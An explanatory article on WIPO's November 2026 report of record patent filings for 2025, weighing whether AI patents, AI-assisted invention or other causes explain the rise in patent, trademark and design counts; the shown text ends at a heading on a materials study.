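# Is AI raising the number of patent, trademark and design filings? WIPO's November 2026 report and the competing explanations

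## What intellectual property filings are and how WIPO counts them

Intellectual property (IP) covers creations of the mind that the law lets someone own, such as inventions, brand names, product designs, and works of literature and art. To get exclusive rights over an invention, brand or product design, a person or company normally has to ask a government office. That request is called a filing, or application. The office may grant or refuse it, or the applicant may abandon it before then.

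The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, adds up these requests each year from figures sent by national and regional offices and publishes the totals in its World Intellectual Property Indicators (WIPI). In the edition published on 18 November 2026, WIPO (2026) counted a record 3.9 million patent applications for 2025, 6% more than the year before. To judge whether artificial intelligence contributed to that rise, readers first need to know that the total counts requests, and that a single invention can lead to none, one or a dozen.

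### Patents, trademarks and designs

A patent gives its holder the exclusive right to exploit an invention commercially, generally for 20 years. The invention must be new, non-obvious and capable of industrial use. In return, the applicant must disclose it in enough detail for others skilled in the field to reproduce it. WIPO does not grant patents. A patent has force only in the territory where it was granted, so a company that wants protection in both Germany and Japan needs a patent from each.

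Many countries also offer a lesser right, the utility model, which typically lasts six to ten years. Most offices grant it without examining the substance of the invention. WIPO excludes utility models from the patent total, which matters for the Chinese figures because applicants in China filed 97.8% of the 3.25 million utility model applications in 2024, according to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Indicators 2025* (2025).

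A trademark is a sign, such as a name, logo or sound, that distinguishes one firm's goods or services from another's. Its owner can stop others from using the same sign or a confusingly similar one, and can renew the right indefinitely for a fee. An industrial design right protects the appearance of a useful article, meaning its lines, colours or shape. It generally lasts five years and can be renewed, up to a total of 15 years in most countries.

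### One application from filing to decision

Suppose a company in Germany invents a valve for battery packs and files a patent application at the German office on 1 March 2024. If the application meets the office's minimum requirements, it gets a filing date and is counted in the patent statistics at that point, before anyone has judged whether the valve is new. Since 2017, China's office has also required the applicant to pay the fees before it counts an application. It previously counted every application it received. Because the figures before and after this change are not comparable, WIPO gives no growth rate for 2017, for China or for the world.

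The office usually publishes an application 18 months after the first filing, so the valve becomes public at the start of September 2025. It then becomes part of the prior art, the public knowledge against which examiners test later inventions. A company that loses interest can withdraw its application before publication, and the public may never learn what it contained.

The office then examines the application by comparing the applicant's claims with the legal standards. In many countries, examination cannot begin until the applicant requests it, and applicants often wait. More than 70% of the pending applications in South Korea and the United Kingdom are awaiting that request, according to WIPO's *Patents highlights*, the web summary of the 2025 edition's patent chapter. Eventually the office grants or refuses the patent, or the applicant withdraws or abandons the application. These outcomes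 vary widely between offices. Of the applications that offices finished processing in 2024, Australia granted 99%, China rejected 29.6% (nearly half a million), and applicants in the United Kingdom withdrew or abandoned 55.1%.

WIPO takes its statistics at different points along this path, and some are much fresher than others.

| What has happened | What WIPO counts | Latest year in the 2025 edition |
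|---|---|---|
| The office has received the application | Patent applications | 2024 |
| The office has published it | Published applications by field of technology | 2023 |
| Related applications at other offices are on record | Patent families | 2022 |
| The office has decided, or the applicant has given up | Grants, rejections, withdrawals | 2024 |
| The owner has kept up the renewal fees | Patents in force | 2024 |

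WIPO warns against comparing patent grants and applications for the same year. Offices granted about 2.1 million patents in 2024 and received 3.7 million applications, but the ratio of 57% is not a success rate, because most of those grants were for applications filed in earlier years. The number of patents an office grants also depends partly on how many examiners it has and how large its backlog is. A surge in filings in 2025 therefore doesn't show how many of the new applications will become patents.

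### One invention, three applications

The German company also wants to sell its valve in the United States and Japan. The Paris Convention, an international agreement of 1883, lets it apply in other countries within 12 months of its first filing and keep that filing's date, called the priority date, as the one that counts against rivals. It files at the American and Japanese offices in February 2025. The three applications for this one valve add one to the world total for 2024 and two to the total for 2025.

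To correct for this, WIPO groups applications into patent families. A family consists of all the applications, at any office, that protect the same invention, so the valve's three applications make one family. A family also includes follow-up applications within a single country, such as when an applicant divides one application into two. Families come closest to a count of inventions, but the figures are delayed by up to three years. The latest figure in the 2025 edition was 2.17 million families, for 2022.

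The German company is unusual in filing abroad at all. About 85.6% of the families that applicants created between 2020 and 2022 involved a single office, and for families from China the share was 96.7%. For the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland, however, more than 70% of families cover two or more offices. Filing abroad takes time and money, and applicants are selective about it, so WIPO treats foreign filings as a rough sign of a valuable invention.

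The three applications can also count toward different countries. A count by office credits one each to Germany, the United States and Japan, while a count by origin credits all three to Germany, where the applicant is resident. WIPO determines origin by the residence of the first applicant named on the form, who may not live where the inventors work. The two counts can move in opposite directions. In 2024 the United States Patent and Trademark Office received 603,194 applications, 0.8% more than in 2023, and about 333,000 of them came from abroad. Applicants living in the United States filed 501,831 applications worldwide that year, 3.7% fewer than in 2023.

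One application at a regional office, such as the European Patent Office, can lead to protection in many countries. WIPO can count such a filing once (the absolute count) or several times, to reflect the territory it covers (the equivalent count). The equivalent count treats one European Union trademark application as 27, one per member state. WIPO's highlights on patents by origin use the absolute count, which makes countries whose applicants rely on a regional office look somewhat less active than they are.

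### The international route

To reach the United States and Japan, the company could instead have filed one international application within the same 12 months under the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT), which WIPO administers and which had 158 member states at the end of 2025. A PCT applicant generally has at least 30 months from the priority date to choose the countries in which to continue. During that time, a searching authority looks for prior art and gives a written opinion on whether the invention seems patentable, and WIPO publishes the application 18 months after the priority date. There is no "international patent", so each national office then examines the application under its own law. WIPO's *PCT Yearly Review 2026* (2026) estimates that applicants filed 275,900 PCT applications in 2025, 0.7% more than in 2024.

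The world total of 3.9 million includes direct filings at national and regional offices plus national phase entries, the steps by which a PCT application moves on to a particular office. The 275,900 PCT applications are not a subset of that total. If the valve had been filed through the PCT, its PCT application would have appeared in the PCT statistics for 2025, and its American and Japanese applications would have been added to the world total only when they entered the national phase, perhaps as late as September 2026. There would still be three national applications and one family, but the filings would be counted over three calendar years.

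The delay is long enough to matter when judging whether AI is raising the number of filings. Offices recorded 645,100 national phase entries in 2024, about 17% of all patent applications that year, and many of these were probably for inventions first filed in 2021 or 2022. If a new tool changed how people invent or write applications in 2025, the change would appear in first filings at applicants' home offices well before it appeared in national phase entries.

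### Counting trademarks and designs

Trademark offices differ in how many classes of goods and services one application can cover. Most use the Nice Classification, an international list that sorts all goods and services into 45 classes. A coffee company that wants its name protected for coffee, clothing and cafés needs three classes. It can put all three in one application in the United States, Japan or South Korea, but must file three applications in Brazil, Mexico or South Africa. WIPO therefore compares countries by class count, the number of classes named in applications, which is three for this company in every country. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reports 15.9 million trademark filings for 2025 in *Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads* (2026). That figure is a class count, and the number of applications is smaller.

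Designs raise the same problem. Some offices accept only one design per application, while the Hague System, WIPO's international route for designs, accepts up to 100. So WIPO uses a design count, the total number of designs in all applications. In 2024, there were 1.22 million applications containing about 1.6 million designs.

Trademark and design totals can thus rise without more applicants or applications, if the same companies name more classes in each trademark application or include more designs in each design application. Patents have no corresponding unit, so a percentage change in classes is not quite comparable to a percentage change in patent applications.

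### Why the 2026 report stops at 2025, and its technology data at 2024

WIPO collects its figures through yearly questionnaires, and offices may take six months or more after the end of a year to supply their data, so a November report can cover nothing later than the previous calendar year. Some offices do not answer in time. For the 2024 patent total, WIPO had data from 135 of 164 offices and estimated the rest, mostly by extending earlier trends. Those 135 offices accounted for 99.7% of the estimated total, so the gaps are too small to explain a 6% rise.

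Revisions matter more when growth is close to zero, because a small one can turn a decline into an increase. The 2025 edition reported that the number of trademark classes fell by 0.1% in 2024, but according to Xinhua, the 2026 edition reports that it grew by 0.1% that year. Late data probably explain the difference. Neither figure is good evidence of a trend.

The breakdown by technology faces a different obstacle, the delay before applications are published. An office can count an application as soon as it receives it, but WIPO needs the published text to place it in a field such as computer technology or pharmaceuticals, and most applications remain unpublished for 18 months. When WIPO announced the record total for 2025 on 18 November 2026, inventions first filed after the middle of May 2025 would normally still have been secret, which affects more than seven months of that year. The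 technology figures in the 2026 edition therefore end with 2024, which *2025年全球专利申请量创新高 中国大幅领先* (Wang, 2026), Xinhua's Chinese-language report, describes as the latest year with complete data.

So WIPO cannot yet give a full worldwide breakdown of the 6% rise by subject, though it can say who filed in 2025 and where.

### Three ways AI could change the counts

A patent application could be about AI techniques or ways of using them. People could use AI to help make an invention in any field, such as a drug or a battery valve. They could also use it to write or prepare the application, regardless of who or what produced the invention.

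One application may belong to all three groups, as when engineers use AI to devise a better way of training neural networks and their attorney uses AI to write it up. The official statistics are far better for identifying AI as a subject than AI as a tool. Offices assign each application symbols from the International Patent Classification according to its technical features, and researchers can search the text once it is public. WIPO's July 2026 study of generative AI, covered in *China Figures Prominently in WIPO Report Showing Generative AI Patent Activity Tripling* (Brachmann, 2026), therefore counted newly published patent families. A battery valve gets the same classification whether or not AI helped to invent it or write the application.

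## What the November 2026 report found and what it says about AI

Patent and trademark filings grew in 2025, while design filings fell. The 2025 figures below come from Xinhua's coverage of the 2026 edition, and most of the 2024 figures come from WIPO's press release on the previous edition.

| Right | 2024 | 2025 | Change in 2024 | Change in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents (applications) | 3.7 million | 3.9 million | +4.9% | +6% |
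| Trademarks (classes) | 15.2 million | 15.9 million | +0.1% (first reported as −0.1%) | +4.1% |
| Designs (designs in applications) | 1.6 million | 1.5 million | +2.2% | −4.3% |

WIPO called the 6% rise in patent filings the fastest in nearly a decade. Filings had already grown for five years in a row after falling 3% in 2019, and WIPO described the 4.9% growth in 2024 as the fastest since 2018. So filings must have grown at about that rate or faster in 2018, four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Growth of about 5% is unusual, but it can happen without generative AI.

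WIPO read the trademark figure as a sign of renewed business activity, which has no particular connection with AI. The 2025 increase was also more a recovery than a boom. Filings fell in 2022 and 2023, barely changed in 2024, and in 2025 were only about 5.4% above their pre-pandemic level. If that level is from 2019, filings have since grown by less than 1% a year on average.

The number of designs fell by about 67,000. Applicants in China accounted for 906,849 designs in 2024, about 58% of the world total, so a 7.4% drop among them would be enough to produce the whole decline. They also accounted for about 7.3 million of the 15.2 million trademark classes that year. For both rights, a change that affects only applicants in China can move the world figure by several percent.

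The patent figures by technology, which end with 2024, show no shift toward computing. Computer technology, the field that includes much of AI, was again the largest, with 13% of published applications, against 13.2% in 2023. Because the total grew, this steady share still means more applications. Applicants have evidently been filing more on subjects other than AI, too. Using a new method, WIPO counted about 613,000 applications on green technologies for 2024, 8.8% more than the year before. Energy storage, including batteries, made up 17.4% of these, smart energy and power grids 15.2%, and air pollution control 11.8%.

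### Where the extra patent applications came from

Offices received 3.9 million patent applications, up 6%, or about 220,000, from 2024. The next table compares country figures from the 2026 edition with those WIPO published a year earlier. The figures count applications by origin, so they include filings abroad.

| Applicants' country | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Share of the world increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
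| Japan | 419,132 | 466,301 | +47,169 (+11.3%) | 21% |
| India | about 76,500 | 105,163 | about +28,700 (+37.5%) | 13% |
| South Korea | 295,722 | 319,210 | +23,488 (+7.9%) | 11% |
| Germany | 133,485 | 132,714 | −771 (−0.6%) | −0.4% |
| United States | 501,831 | 489,766 | −12,065 (−2.4%) | −5% |
| China and all other countries | about 2.25 million | about 2.39 million | about +134,000 (+6%) | 61% |

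The changes for Japan, South Korea, Germany and the United States are calculated from the 2024 figures WIPO first published, which it may have revised since. Small revisions are common, but only a very large one would undo Japan's increase. This does not affect India's 2024 figure, which is calculated from the 37.5% growth rate in the 2026 edition.

The headline of WIPO's press release was about India passing 100,000 applications, but applicants in Japan added many more than those in India did. Japan's total rose by 47,000, or 11.3%, which is a lot for a country that was already filing more than 400,000 applications a year. Some of the added applications may be filings abroad for older inventions, so the rise does not mean there were 47,000 more inventions.

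India's growth was faster but less of a change from earlier years. By WIPO's count, filings there grew by double digits every year from 2019 to 2024. The 2024 increase was 19.1%, mainly because residents filed more at home. If filings had grown at that rate again in 2025, India would have reached about 91,000 applications. The actual total was about 14,000 higher, and that growth beyond the 2024 rate made up about 6% of the world increase.

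China's contribution is harder to work out because Xinhua gives the Chinese total only as 1.9 million, and WIPO gave 1.8 million the year before. Those rounded figures allow an increase of almost zero to almost 200,000. The rest of the table narrows the range. The five other countries listed individually added about 86,500 applications, which leaves about 134,000 of the world increase for China and the remaining countries. Those remaining countries filed a little under half a million applications in 2024. If their filings rose or fell by no more than 5%, China added between 110,000 and 160,000, or between half and three-quarters of the world increase.

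That would make China the largest source of growth in 2025, as it was in 2024, but with a smaller share of the increase. WIPO reported that applicants in China filed at least 153,072 more applications in 2024 than in 2023, out of a world increase of about 172,000. For China to have matched that increase in 2025, filings from the countries outside the table would have had to fall by about 20,000, or 4%. That is possible, but it is more likely that China added somewhat fewer applications than in 2024 and that other countries caused growth to speed up from 4.9% to 6%. Japan, India and South Korea together added about 99,000 applications in 2025, whereas all countries outside China added a net total of no more than about 20,000 in 2024.

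This matters for the AI question because the level of growth and the change in growth may have different causes. Asia's share of all patent applications rose from 61.9% in 2015 to 71.2% in 2025, mostly because of China, which now accounts for 68.5% of the Asian total and therefore nearly half of the world total. That shift was under way long before chatbots could draft patent claims. Japan, which had the largest increase outside China, is the first place to look for evidence that AI made 2025 different.

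Filings by applicants in the United States fell for a second year, by 2.4% after a 3.7% fall in 2024. Several of the leading AI companies are American, so this decline counts against the simple explanation that AI raises filings wherever people develop and use it. It doesn't show that AI had no effect there, because American filings might have fallen further without it.

### What Daren Tang said about AI

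WIPO's statement on AI comes from its Director General, Daren Tang, who made it in the report itself, according to Wang. Tang said that the IP system had kept going in 2025 despite greater geopolitical and economic uncertainty. He said companies are investing in technology-based growth and countries are embracing innovation as a route to development and prosperity. In Xinhua's English account, he then described "artificial intelligence and other digital technologies accelerating these trends".

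The English account quotes Tang's opening sentence but only paraphrases the part about AI, and the paraphrase varies with the language. In Wang's Chinese version, AI and other digital technologies give the trends strong momentum. In Xinhua's French account, *Les dépôts mondiaux de demandes de brevet atteignent un niveau record* (2026), they reinforce the trends. Something can reinforce a trend without speeding it up, so it would be a mistake to infer much from the word "accelerating".

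The three versions agree on the more important point, which is that the trends are investment by companies and the embrace of innovation by countries. Tang did not say that AI accelerated filings. To link the remark to the 6% rise, a reader has to assume that AI encourages investment in technology and that this investment leads people to file more applications. That is plausible, and Tang may well have had it in mind, since the remark accompanied a report on filings. But Xinhua's accounts include no figure, survey or example from Tang to support it.

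Tang's remark also concerns the IP system as a whole, not patents in particular. Filings for designs, one of that system's three main rights, fell by 4.3% in 2025. If AI pushes up filings in general, something else must have more than offset its effect on designs.

In sum, AI may be influencing filings. That is a weak claim because it leaves out the size of the effect, which depends on how many applications people would have filed in 2025 without AI. They filed about 3.68 million in 2024. If filings would have grown by 5% anyway, AI added one percentage point, or about 37,000 applications. If they would have grown by only 2%, AI added about 147,000. If they would have fallen, AI is responsible for more than the entire increase. Tang's remark is compatible with all three cases, and nobody can tell which is correct from the world total alone.

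Tang also did not specify how AI would raise filings. The reference to investment in technology fits patents on AI itself best, and AI as an aid to invention somewhat less well. Tang did not mention drafting. Tang also grouped AI with other digital technologies, so even a good measurement of what Tang described would not separate the effect of AI from that of, for example, cloud computing or faster mobile networks.

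Some news outlets described AI as a cause of the filings, which is more than Tang claimed in any of Xinhua's versions. Observador published a story from the Portuguese news agency Lusa as *Pedidos globais de patentes batem recordes impulsionados pela IA* (2026), which translates as "Global patent applications break records driven by AI". Executive Digest (2026) ran it under the same title and wrote that the rise of technologies such as AI had contributed to the record. In its own summary, directly under the headline, Observador does not mention AI. It notes that the record coincided with strong economic expansion, more investment in research and development (R&D) and lighter taxes on new businesses.

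### How WIPO had linked AI to filings before

When WIPO announced in November 2025 that patent filings had grown 4.9% to a record in 2024, Tang did not mention AI in his statement. He credited innovation as a driver of growth, confidence in the IP system and the efforts of governments. WIPO's press release said the increase came mainly from more filings by residents of China, India, South Korea and Japan. The next year, growth was about one percentage point higher, and Tang mentioned AI. WIPO may have seen something new in its data, or AI may simply have become a more natural topic for the head of a technology agency.

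WIPO made a more direct connection in a release of 6 March 2026 on international applications under the PCT, reproduced in *WIPO report on filings in 2025* (2026). WIPO wrote that increasing investment in and use of AI were "helping to fuel this growth". "This growth" could mean the rise in PCT applications, which was only 0.7%, or the wider rise of digital technologies, which WIPO had mentioned just before.

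The March release did include some evidence. Digital communication was the largest field among published PCT applications, at 11.1%, and semiconductors were among the fastest-growing of the leading fields. Both are relevant to AI, which runs on advanced chips in data centres with fast connections. But chips also go into cars and phones, and digital communication includes mobile networks that would exist without AI. The figures also lag behind invention. Because of the 18-month delay before publication, most of the PCT applications that WIPO published in 2025 were for inventions first filed between mid-2023 and mid-2024. Growth in a field's published applications in 2025 therefore mainly reflects what companies were inventing one or two years earlier.

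WIPO's Global Innovation Index, published in September, compares almost 140 economies each year on what they put into innovation and what they get out of it. According to 闫 (2026), in *AI reshapes innovation investment as deep-science startups boom*, WIPO said that AI was driving a rebound in R&D spending and in venture capital, which is money invested in young companies in exchange for part ownership. 王 (2026), in Xinhua's Chinese-language article *世界知识产权组织报告：人工智能正在重塑创新投资*, reports that worldwide R&D spending grew by more than 3.3% in 2025 after inflation. Business R&D grew by 5.8%, to a record $1.5 trillion. Venture capital rose by 28% to $510 billion, its largest annual increase since 2021. AI deals made up 53% of venture capital in 2025 and 77% in the first half of 2026.

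These numbers support the part of Tang's remark about companies well. Businesses did put more money into technology in 2025, and over half of the venture capital went into AI. But the numbers don't show that this investment led to more applications. Research often takes years to produce something worth patenting, so many of the applications that offices received in 2025 must have come from work that companies paid for earlier. The similar growth in business R&D (5.8%) and patent filings (6%) that year is therefore not enough to show that one caused the other. Venture capital is even less directly connected to filings, because a start-up can spend it on computing power and salaries without filing anything.

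The September figures also make it harder to separate AI from other causes. Observador's summary presents R&D investment as part of the economic background to the record, but WIPO had said two months earlier that AI was one reason for the increase in R&D. If WIPO is right, some of the apparent effect of higher research budgets is an indirect effect of AI, and an analyst who subtracted the effect of R&D before looking for one from AI would understate AI's role. Attributing all the patents that result from that $1.5 trillion to AI would overstate its role, because companies would have spent a large part of the money anyway.

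WIPO has also counted AI patents directly. In its July study, summarised in WIPO's *The GenAI Landscape Is Getting Bigger And More Competitive*, published patent families on generative AI rose from about 14,000 in 2023 to more than 37,000 in 2025.

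## First explanation: more patents on AI itself

The most direct way for AI to raise patent filings is for people to invent more AI and patent it. There is a good case that they have, because companies have put huge sums into the technology since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and technology companies routinely patent what their engineers build. The timing fits too. Research that began in 2023 would lead to applications in 2023 and 2024, and offices would publish most of these in 2024 and 2025. WIPO's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a survey of patents published up to 2023, predicted such an increase when most of the applications had not yet been published.

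The predicted wave of AI patents has arrived. According to WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI*, released in July 2026, published patent families on generative AI rose from about 14,000 in 2023 to 18,862 in 2024 and 37,808 in 2025. They had grown by about 45% a year between 2017 and 2023, and they doubled in 2025. The forecast deserves some weight because it came true, but it covered only AI patents. Whether there are enough of them to affect a world total of 3.9 million depends on what WIPO counted.

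### How WIPO identifies generative AI patents

Generative AI means systems that produce content, such as text, images or computer code. Patent offices create a new class only after a technology has become popular, and in 2024 they still had none specifically for generative AI. Keyword searches are also unreliable, because a camera that uses AI somewhere in its processing also "generates" an image, though nobody would call it generative AI.

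WIPO and the analytics firm EconSight first gathered every patent that might qualify as a generative AI patent, using keywords, patent classes and about a hundred prompts to an AI search tool. They then filtered the results with BERT, a Google language model better suited to sorting text than to writing it. They trained the filter on examples of generative AI patents and near misses, meaning patents on other kinds of machine learning.

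In a test on a sample, one in five of the families the filter accepted was not about generative AI (a precision of 0.8), and the filter missed one in ten of the families that were about it (a recall of 0.9). These errors partly cancel out. If the same rates applied in 2025, the count of 37,808 families would imply a true total of about 33,600.

The study dates each family by the year of its first publication. It assigns families to the countries where the inventors live, whereas WIPI uses the applicant's country.

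### Countries and companies

Inventors in China account for over 43,000 of the roughly 56,700 generative AI patent families published in 2024 and 2025, or about three-quarters. The United States is second. Its annual number rose from about 1,185 in 2023 to over 4,380 in 2025, according to WIPO, yet applicants in the United States filed fewer patent applications overall in both 2024 and 2025. Generative AI patents can nearly quadruple without raising the country's total because 4,380 families is still less than 1% of the roughly 490,000 applications its residents file each year.

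Japan's rise was steeper, from 398 families to 3,835, and it came mostly from one company. SoftBank, a telecommunications and investment group that is among OpenAI's largest backers, owns 2,985 generative AI families. It filed nearly all of them in 2023, and they were published in 2025. That made it the largest owner in the world, ahead of three Chinese companies that had built up their portfolios over years: Tencent (2,702), the insurer Ping An (2,240) and Baidu (1,902). SoftBank accounted for almost a sixth of the worldwide increase in generative AI families between 2024 and 2025.

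Japan's total filings rose by about 47,000 applications in 2025, the largest increase outside China. SoftBank's first filings can't explain this increase because they were counted in the world total for 2023. Other applicants in Japan together had only about 850 generative AI families published in 2025. If SoftBank ran a second campaign in 2025, part of it could still be unpublished, but a campaign the size of the first would explain only about 6% of Japan's increase.

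Companies also don't always patent what they build, so more AI research may not bring a proportional rise in patents. OpenAI held only 35 patent filings worldwide in late 2025, compared with 1,083 generative AI families for Alphabet, Google's parent company, and 865 for Microsoft. WIPO thinks OpenAI relies mainly on trade secrets and moving fast.

If AI is spreading to other industries, its effect on filings could extend well beyond software companies. In WIPO's press release on the study, Daren Tang said that large enterprises in finance, telecommunications and infrastructure were now filing too. Scherer (2026), in *AI patent surge signals broader global and industrial reach*, likewise described AI as developing into a general-purpose technology, with uses throughout the economy. The best example is State Grid, China's main electricity company, which had 291 generative AI patent families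 published up to 2023 and 853 in the next two years. The German manufacturer Bosch has also joined the 25 largest owners of these patents. The change is less clear in finance, since Ping An was already the second-largest owner in the 2024 survey.

That survey also sorted patents by use, assigning 5,346 families from 2014 to 2023 to life and medical sciences, 4,976 to document management and publishing, and 2,528 to industry and manufacturing. It could not match nearly 30,000 families to any specific application. The 2026 update does not repeat this breakdown, so the evidence for a wider spread since 2023 comes mainly from who owns the patents. Ownership is an imperfect guide to use, since a power company's patent could cover a customer-service chatbot.

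### Are there enough AI patents to explain the rise?

The 37,808 generative AI patent families published in 2025 are equal to about 1% of that year's 3.9 million patent applications. That is about 19,000 more families than in 2024, an increase equal to 9% of the increase in applications. This explanation would be minor if it covered only generative AI, but it also covers other kinds of AI.

But most AI patents cover other things, such as recognising faces or predicting when a machine will fail. WIPO gives generative AI's share of all AI-related families for three years, so the total number of AI-related families in those years can be calculated.

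| Year of publication | Generative AI families | Share of AI-related families | All AI-related families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about 1,500 | 4.2% | about 36,000 |
| 2023 | about 14,000 | 6.1% | about 230,000 |
| 2025 | 37,808 | 8.7% | about 435,000 |

WIPO states the 2025 total as more than 435,000, but the 2017 and 2023 totals are calculated from the shares. The 2017 total also relies on a count of generative AI families worked back from WIPO's growth rate. Because the 6.1% share is for 2023, not 2024, AI-related families took two years to almost double, growing about 38% a year.

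AI-related patent families had grown almost as fast before, by about 36% a year from 2017 to 2023. Generative AI patenting rose sharply after ChatGPT, but AI patenting as a whole mostly kept to its earlier pace. Total patent filings fell in 2019 despite that growth. Still, a steady growth rate adds more patents each year as the base gets larger. AI-related families rose by an average of about 32,000 a year between 2017 and 2023, and by about 103,000 a year between 2023 and 2025. The world total rose by about 172,000 applications in 2024 and 220,000 in 2025. If these figures are taken at face value, patents on AI could account for around half of the recent growth.

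This is the best number in favour of the explanation, but it compares patent families with individual applications. If the German battery valve from earlier were an AI invention, WIPO's study would count it as one family in 2025, whereas the WIPI totals include its three applications, one in 2024 and two in 2025.

The difference in timing matters more here, because most families published in 2025 began with applications filed in 2023 or 2024. The delay is shorter in China, where the office often publishes applications before 18 months have passed. The AI figures for 2025 are therefore better evidence about the 4.9% growth in patent filings in 2024 than about the 6% growth in 2025. AI filings probably kept rising in 2025, but offices will not finish publishing that year's first filings until the middle of 2027.

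Comparing AI-related patent families with all patent families avoids part of the problem. WIPO's latest count of all families, for 2022, is 2.17 million. The 230,000 AI-related families published in 2023, many of them first filed in 2021 or 2022, equal about 11% of that. This share is rough because the two counts define a family slightly differently. It suggests that AI already accounted for about a tenth of patented inventions before ChatGPT could have had much effect.

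Few generative AI patent families include applications in more than one country. WIPO found that the number published in at least two jurisdictions rose from 1,931 in 2023 to 3,297 in 2025, but their share of the total fell from about 14% to 9%. Chinese applicants file mostly at home, and some recent families will be extended to other countries later. Even so, the number of families that applicants thought worth the cost of foreign protection grew much more slowly than the number of other families.

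Grants are further behind. In July 2026, the data company IFI CLAIMS reported that AI patent grants had passed 100,000 worldwide for the first time (Esfandiari, 2026, *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time*). That is about 5% of the 2.1 million patents that offices granted in 2024. IFI CLAIMS and WIPO may define AI differently, so the 100,000 grants are hard to compare with WIPO's 435,000 published families.

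### Did AI patents add to the total or replace others?

Even a perfect count of AI patents would not show what applicants would have filed without AI. A company that moves 50 engineers from database software to language models may file the same number of applications as before, on a different subject. That would increase the number of AI patents without increasing the total.

The figures for computer technology suggest that something like this has happened. If AI-related patent families grew at their average rate, there were almost 90,000 more of them in 2024 than in 2023. If all of these had been additional computing patents, computer technology's share of published applications would have risen by about two percentage points. Instead it fell slightly, from 13.2% to the 13% that Xinhua reports for 2024. International applications show no AI surge in the field either. According to WIPO, computer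 technology made up 9.6% of the PCT applications published in 2025 and grew more slowly than digital communication and semiconductors, which each grew by 6.1%.

One possible reason is that many AI patents fall in other fields. A method for spotting tumours in scans may count as medical technology, and one for balancing an electricity grid as electrical machinery. Those patents could be adding to the total. The other is that AI patents have displaced other computing patents, in which case they explain little of the rise in the total. Both are probably happening, but the published shares do not show how much each contributes.

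### The relabelling objection

Applicants could also describe the same kinds of inventions differently. For example, in 2019 the attorney for a company with delivery-scheduling software might have called its central part an optimisation module. In 2024 the attorney calls it an AI scheduling engine and adds that it may include a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The company files one application either way, so relabelling raises the number of AI patents but not the total. The more relabelling there is, the less the growth in AI patents can explain the growth in total filings.

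The terms applicants use do change with fashion. An autoregressive model predicts each item in a sequence from the ones before it, which is also how LLMs write text. Between 2023 and 2025, patent families described as using LLMs rose from 881 to over 14,100, while those described as using autoregressive models rose only from 126 to 557. WIPO says the likely explanation is that applicants now prefer the newer term. This change doesn't affect the generative AI total, because WIPO counts both kinds as generative AI. But LLM patents made up more than half of the growth in generative AI families, so the measured growth depends a good deal on how people use the term "LLM".

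WIPO's search for LLM patents is also unusually broad. For other model types, such as the diffusion models behind many image generators, WIPO searches titles, abstracts and claims. For LLMs it also searches the description, the long explanatory part of a patent, where an attorney can list optional components with almost no effort. The search is limited to certain patent classes, but one of these covers forecasting and optimisation for business, and the delivery software could well be classified there.

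However, patents are classified by their technical features, so calling a program intelligent should not be enough to get it classified as a neural network. A passing mention of an LLM is enough to get a patent into WIPO's first pool, but the BERT filter can still remove it.

Relabelling could explain the whole increase only if the filter had also become very imprecise. If its precision fell from 0.8 to 0.6 for patents published in 2025, because so many attorneys had started to mention LLMs, about 25,000 of the families would still be real, twice the corrected figure for 2023. Precision would have to fall to about 0.3 to wipe out the growth since 2023, and it is hard to believe that seven in ten of the accepted families were mistakes.

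According to the patent-analysis organisation Unified Patents, EconSight has since built a stricter set of training examples. Two language models examined each patent, including its description, and EconSight removed the patents on which they disagreed. People checked about 2% of the patents by hand. Unified Patents used these examples to train a classifier that scored 0.98 on a measure combining precision and recall, against 0.85 for WIPO's filter. The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because the removed patents were the difficult cases, and relabelled software is likely to be among them. WIPO does not say that it used the newer examples in its 2026 update.

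The reply is much weaker for AI patents as a whole. WIPO trained its filter to separate generative AI from other machine learning, not to separate AI from ordinary software labelled as AI. The 2026 update also does not define the AI-related patents in its total of 435,000. WIPO has described in detail how it counted generative AI patents, but these are too few to explain much of the rise in filings. The larger AI total could explain a substantial part of the rise, but relabelling is harder to rule out there.

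### Filings that this explanation does not cover

Patents on AI cannot account for growth in unrelated fields. Green-technology applications rose by about 50,000 in 2024, more than twice the largest annual increase in generative AI patent families. Some of these applications overlap with AI, for instance in power grid management. But a patent on a new battery chemistry or a filter for factory smoke is not a patent on AI, although its inventors may have used AI to develop it.

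A rise in AI patents would not itself add trademark filings, but new AI products need names, and AI companies presumably register many of them. WIPO reports that in 2025 the class that includes computer hardware and software was the most common in applications through its international trademark system, with 10.8% of the total. That class also covers phones, games and many other electronic products, so the figure doesn't measure how many of the names are for AI.

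Nor would it add a design filing, since a better way to train a neural network has no appearance to protect.

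## Second explanation: more inventions made with AI

If AI makes researchers more productive, it could raise filings in every field of technology, including fields where applications never mention AI. A rise in filings would matter most under this explanation, because it would mean people are inventing more.

### How AI could lead to more inventions

Suppose a chemical company wants a battery electrolyte that does not catch fire. Its chemists think up candidates, make the most promising ones and test them. If they can test 200 compounds a year and one in 50 works, they find four. The company then gives them an AI model, trained on known compounds, that proposes candidates likely to have the properties they want. If one in 25 of these works, the same 200 tests yield eight usable compounds. Some of the extra four will be new and non-obvious enough to patent, so the company files more applications.

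That outcome isn't guaranteed. The company might run only 100 tests, find the same four compounds as before and keep the savings. It might put several related compounds into one application. The model could also propose compounds that nobody can make or that have no use, and the chemists would waste tests on them.

Companies use AI in this kind of research. PYMNTS's *Patent Offices Race to Define Who Owns Agentic AI Inventions* (2026), a trade-press article, describes AI agents as active participants in drug discovery, chip design and materials research. It is much less clear how many patent applications have resulted. The article also says that WIPO named AI and computer technology as the core drivers of growth in 2024, but WIPO's press release on the 2024 figures attributed the growth mainly to residents of four Asian countries.

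The best-known applications for inventions credited to AI are for a food container and a flashing light, rather than for drugs, chips or materials. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, applied for US patents on both and named his AI system, DABUS, as the only inventor. If his account is right, AI-made inventions can lead to filings. But these two applications are famous because of the legal dispute that followed, and they don't show how often AI-made inventions are filed.

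### The materials study that MIT disowned

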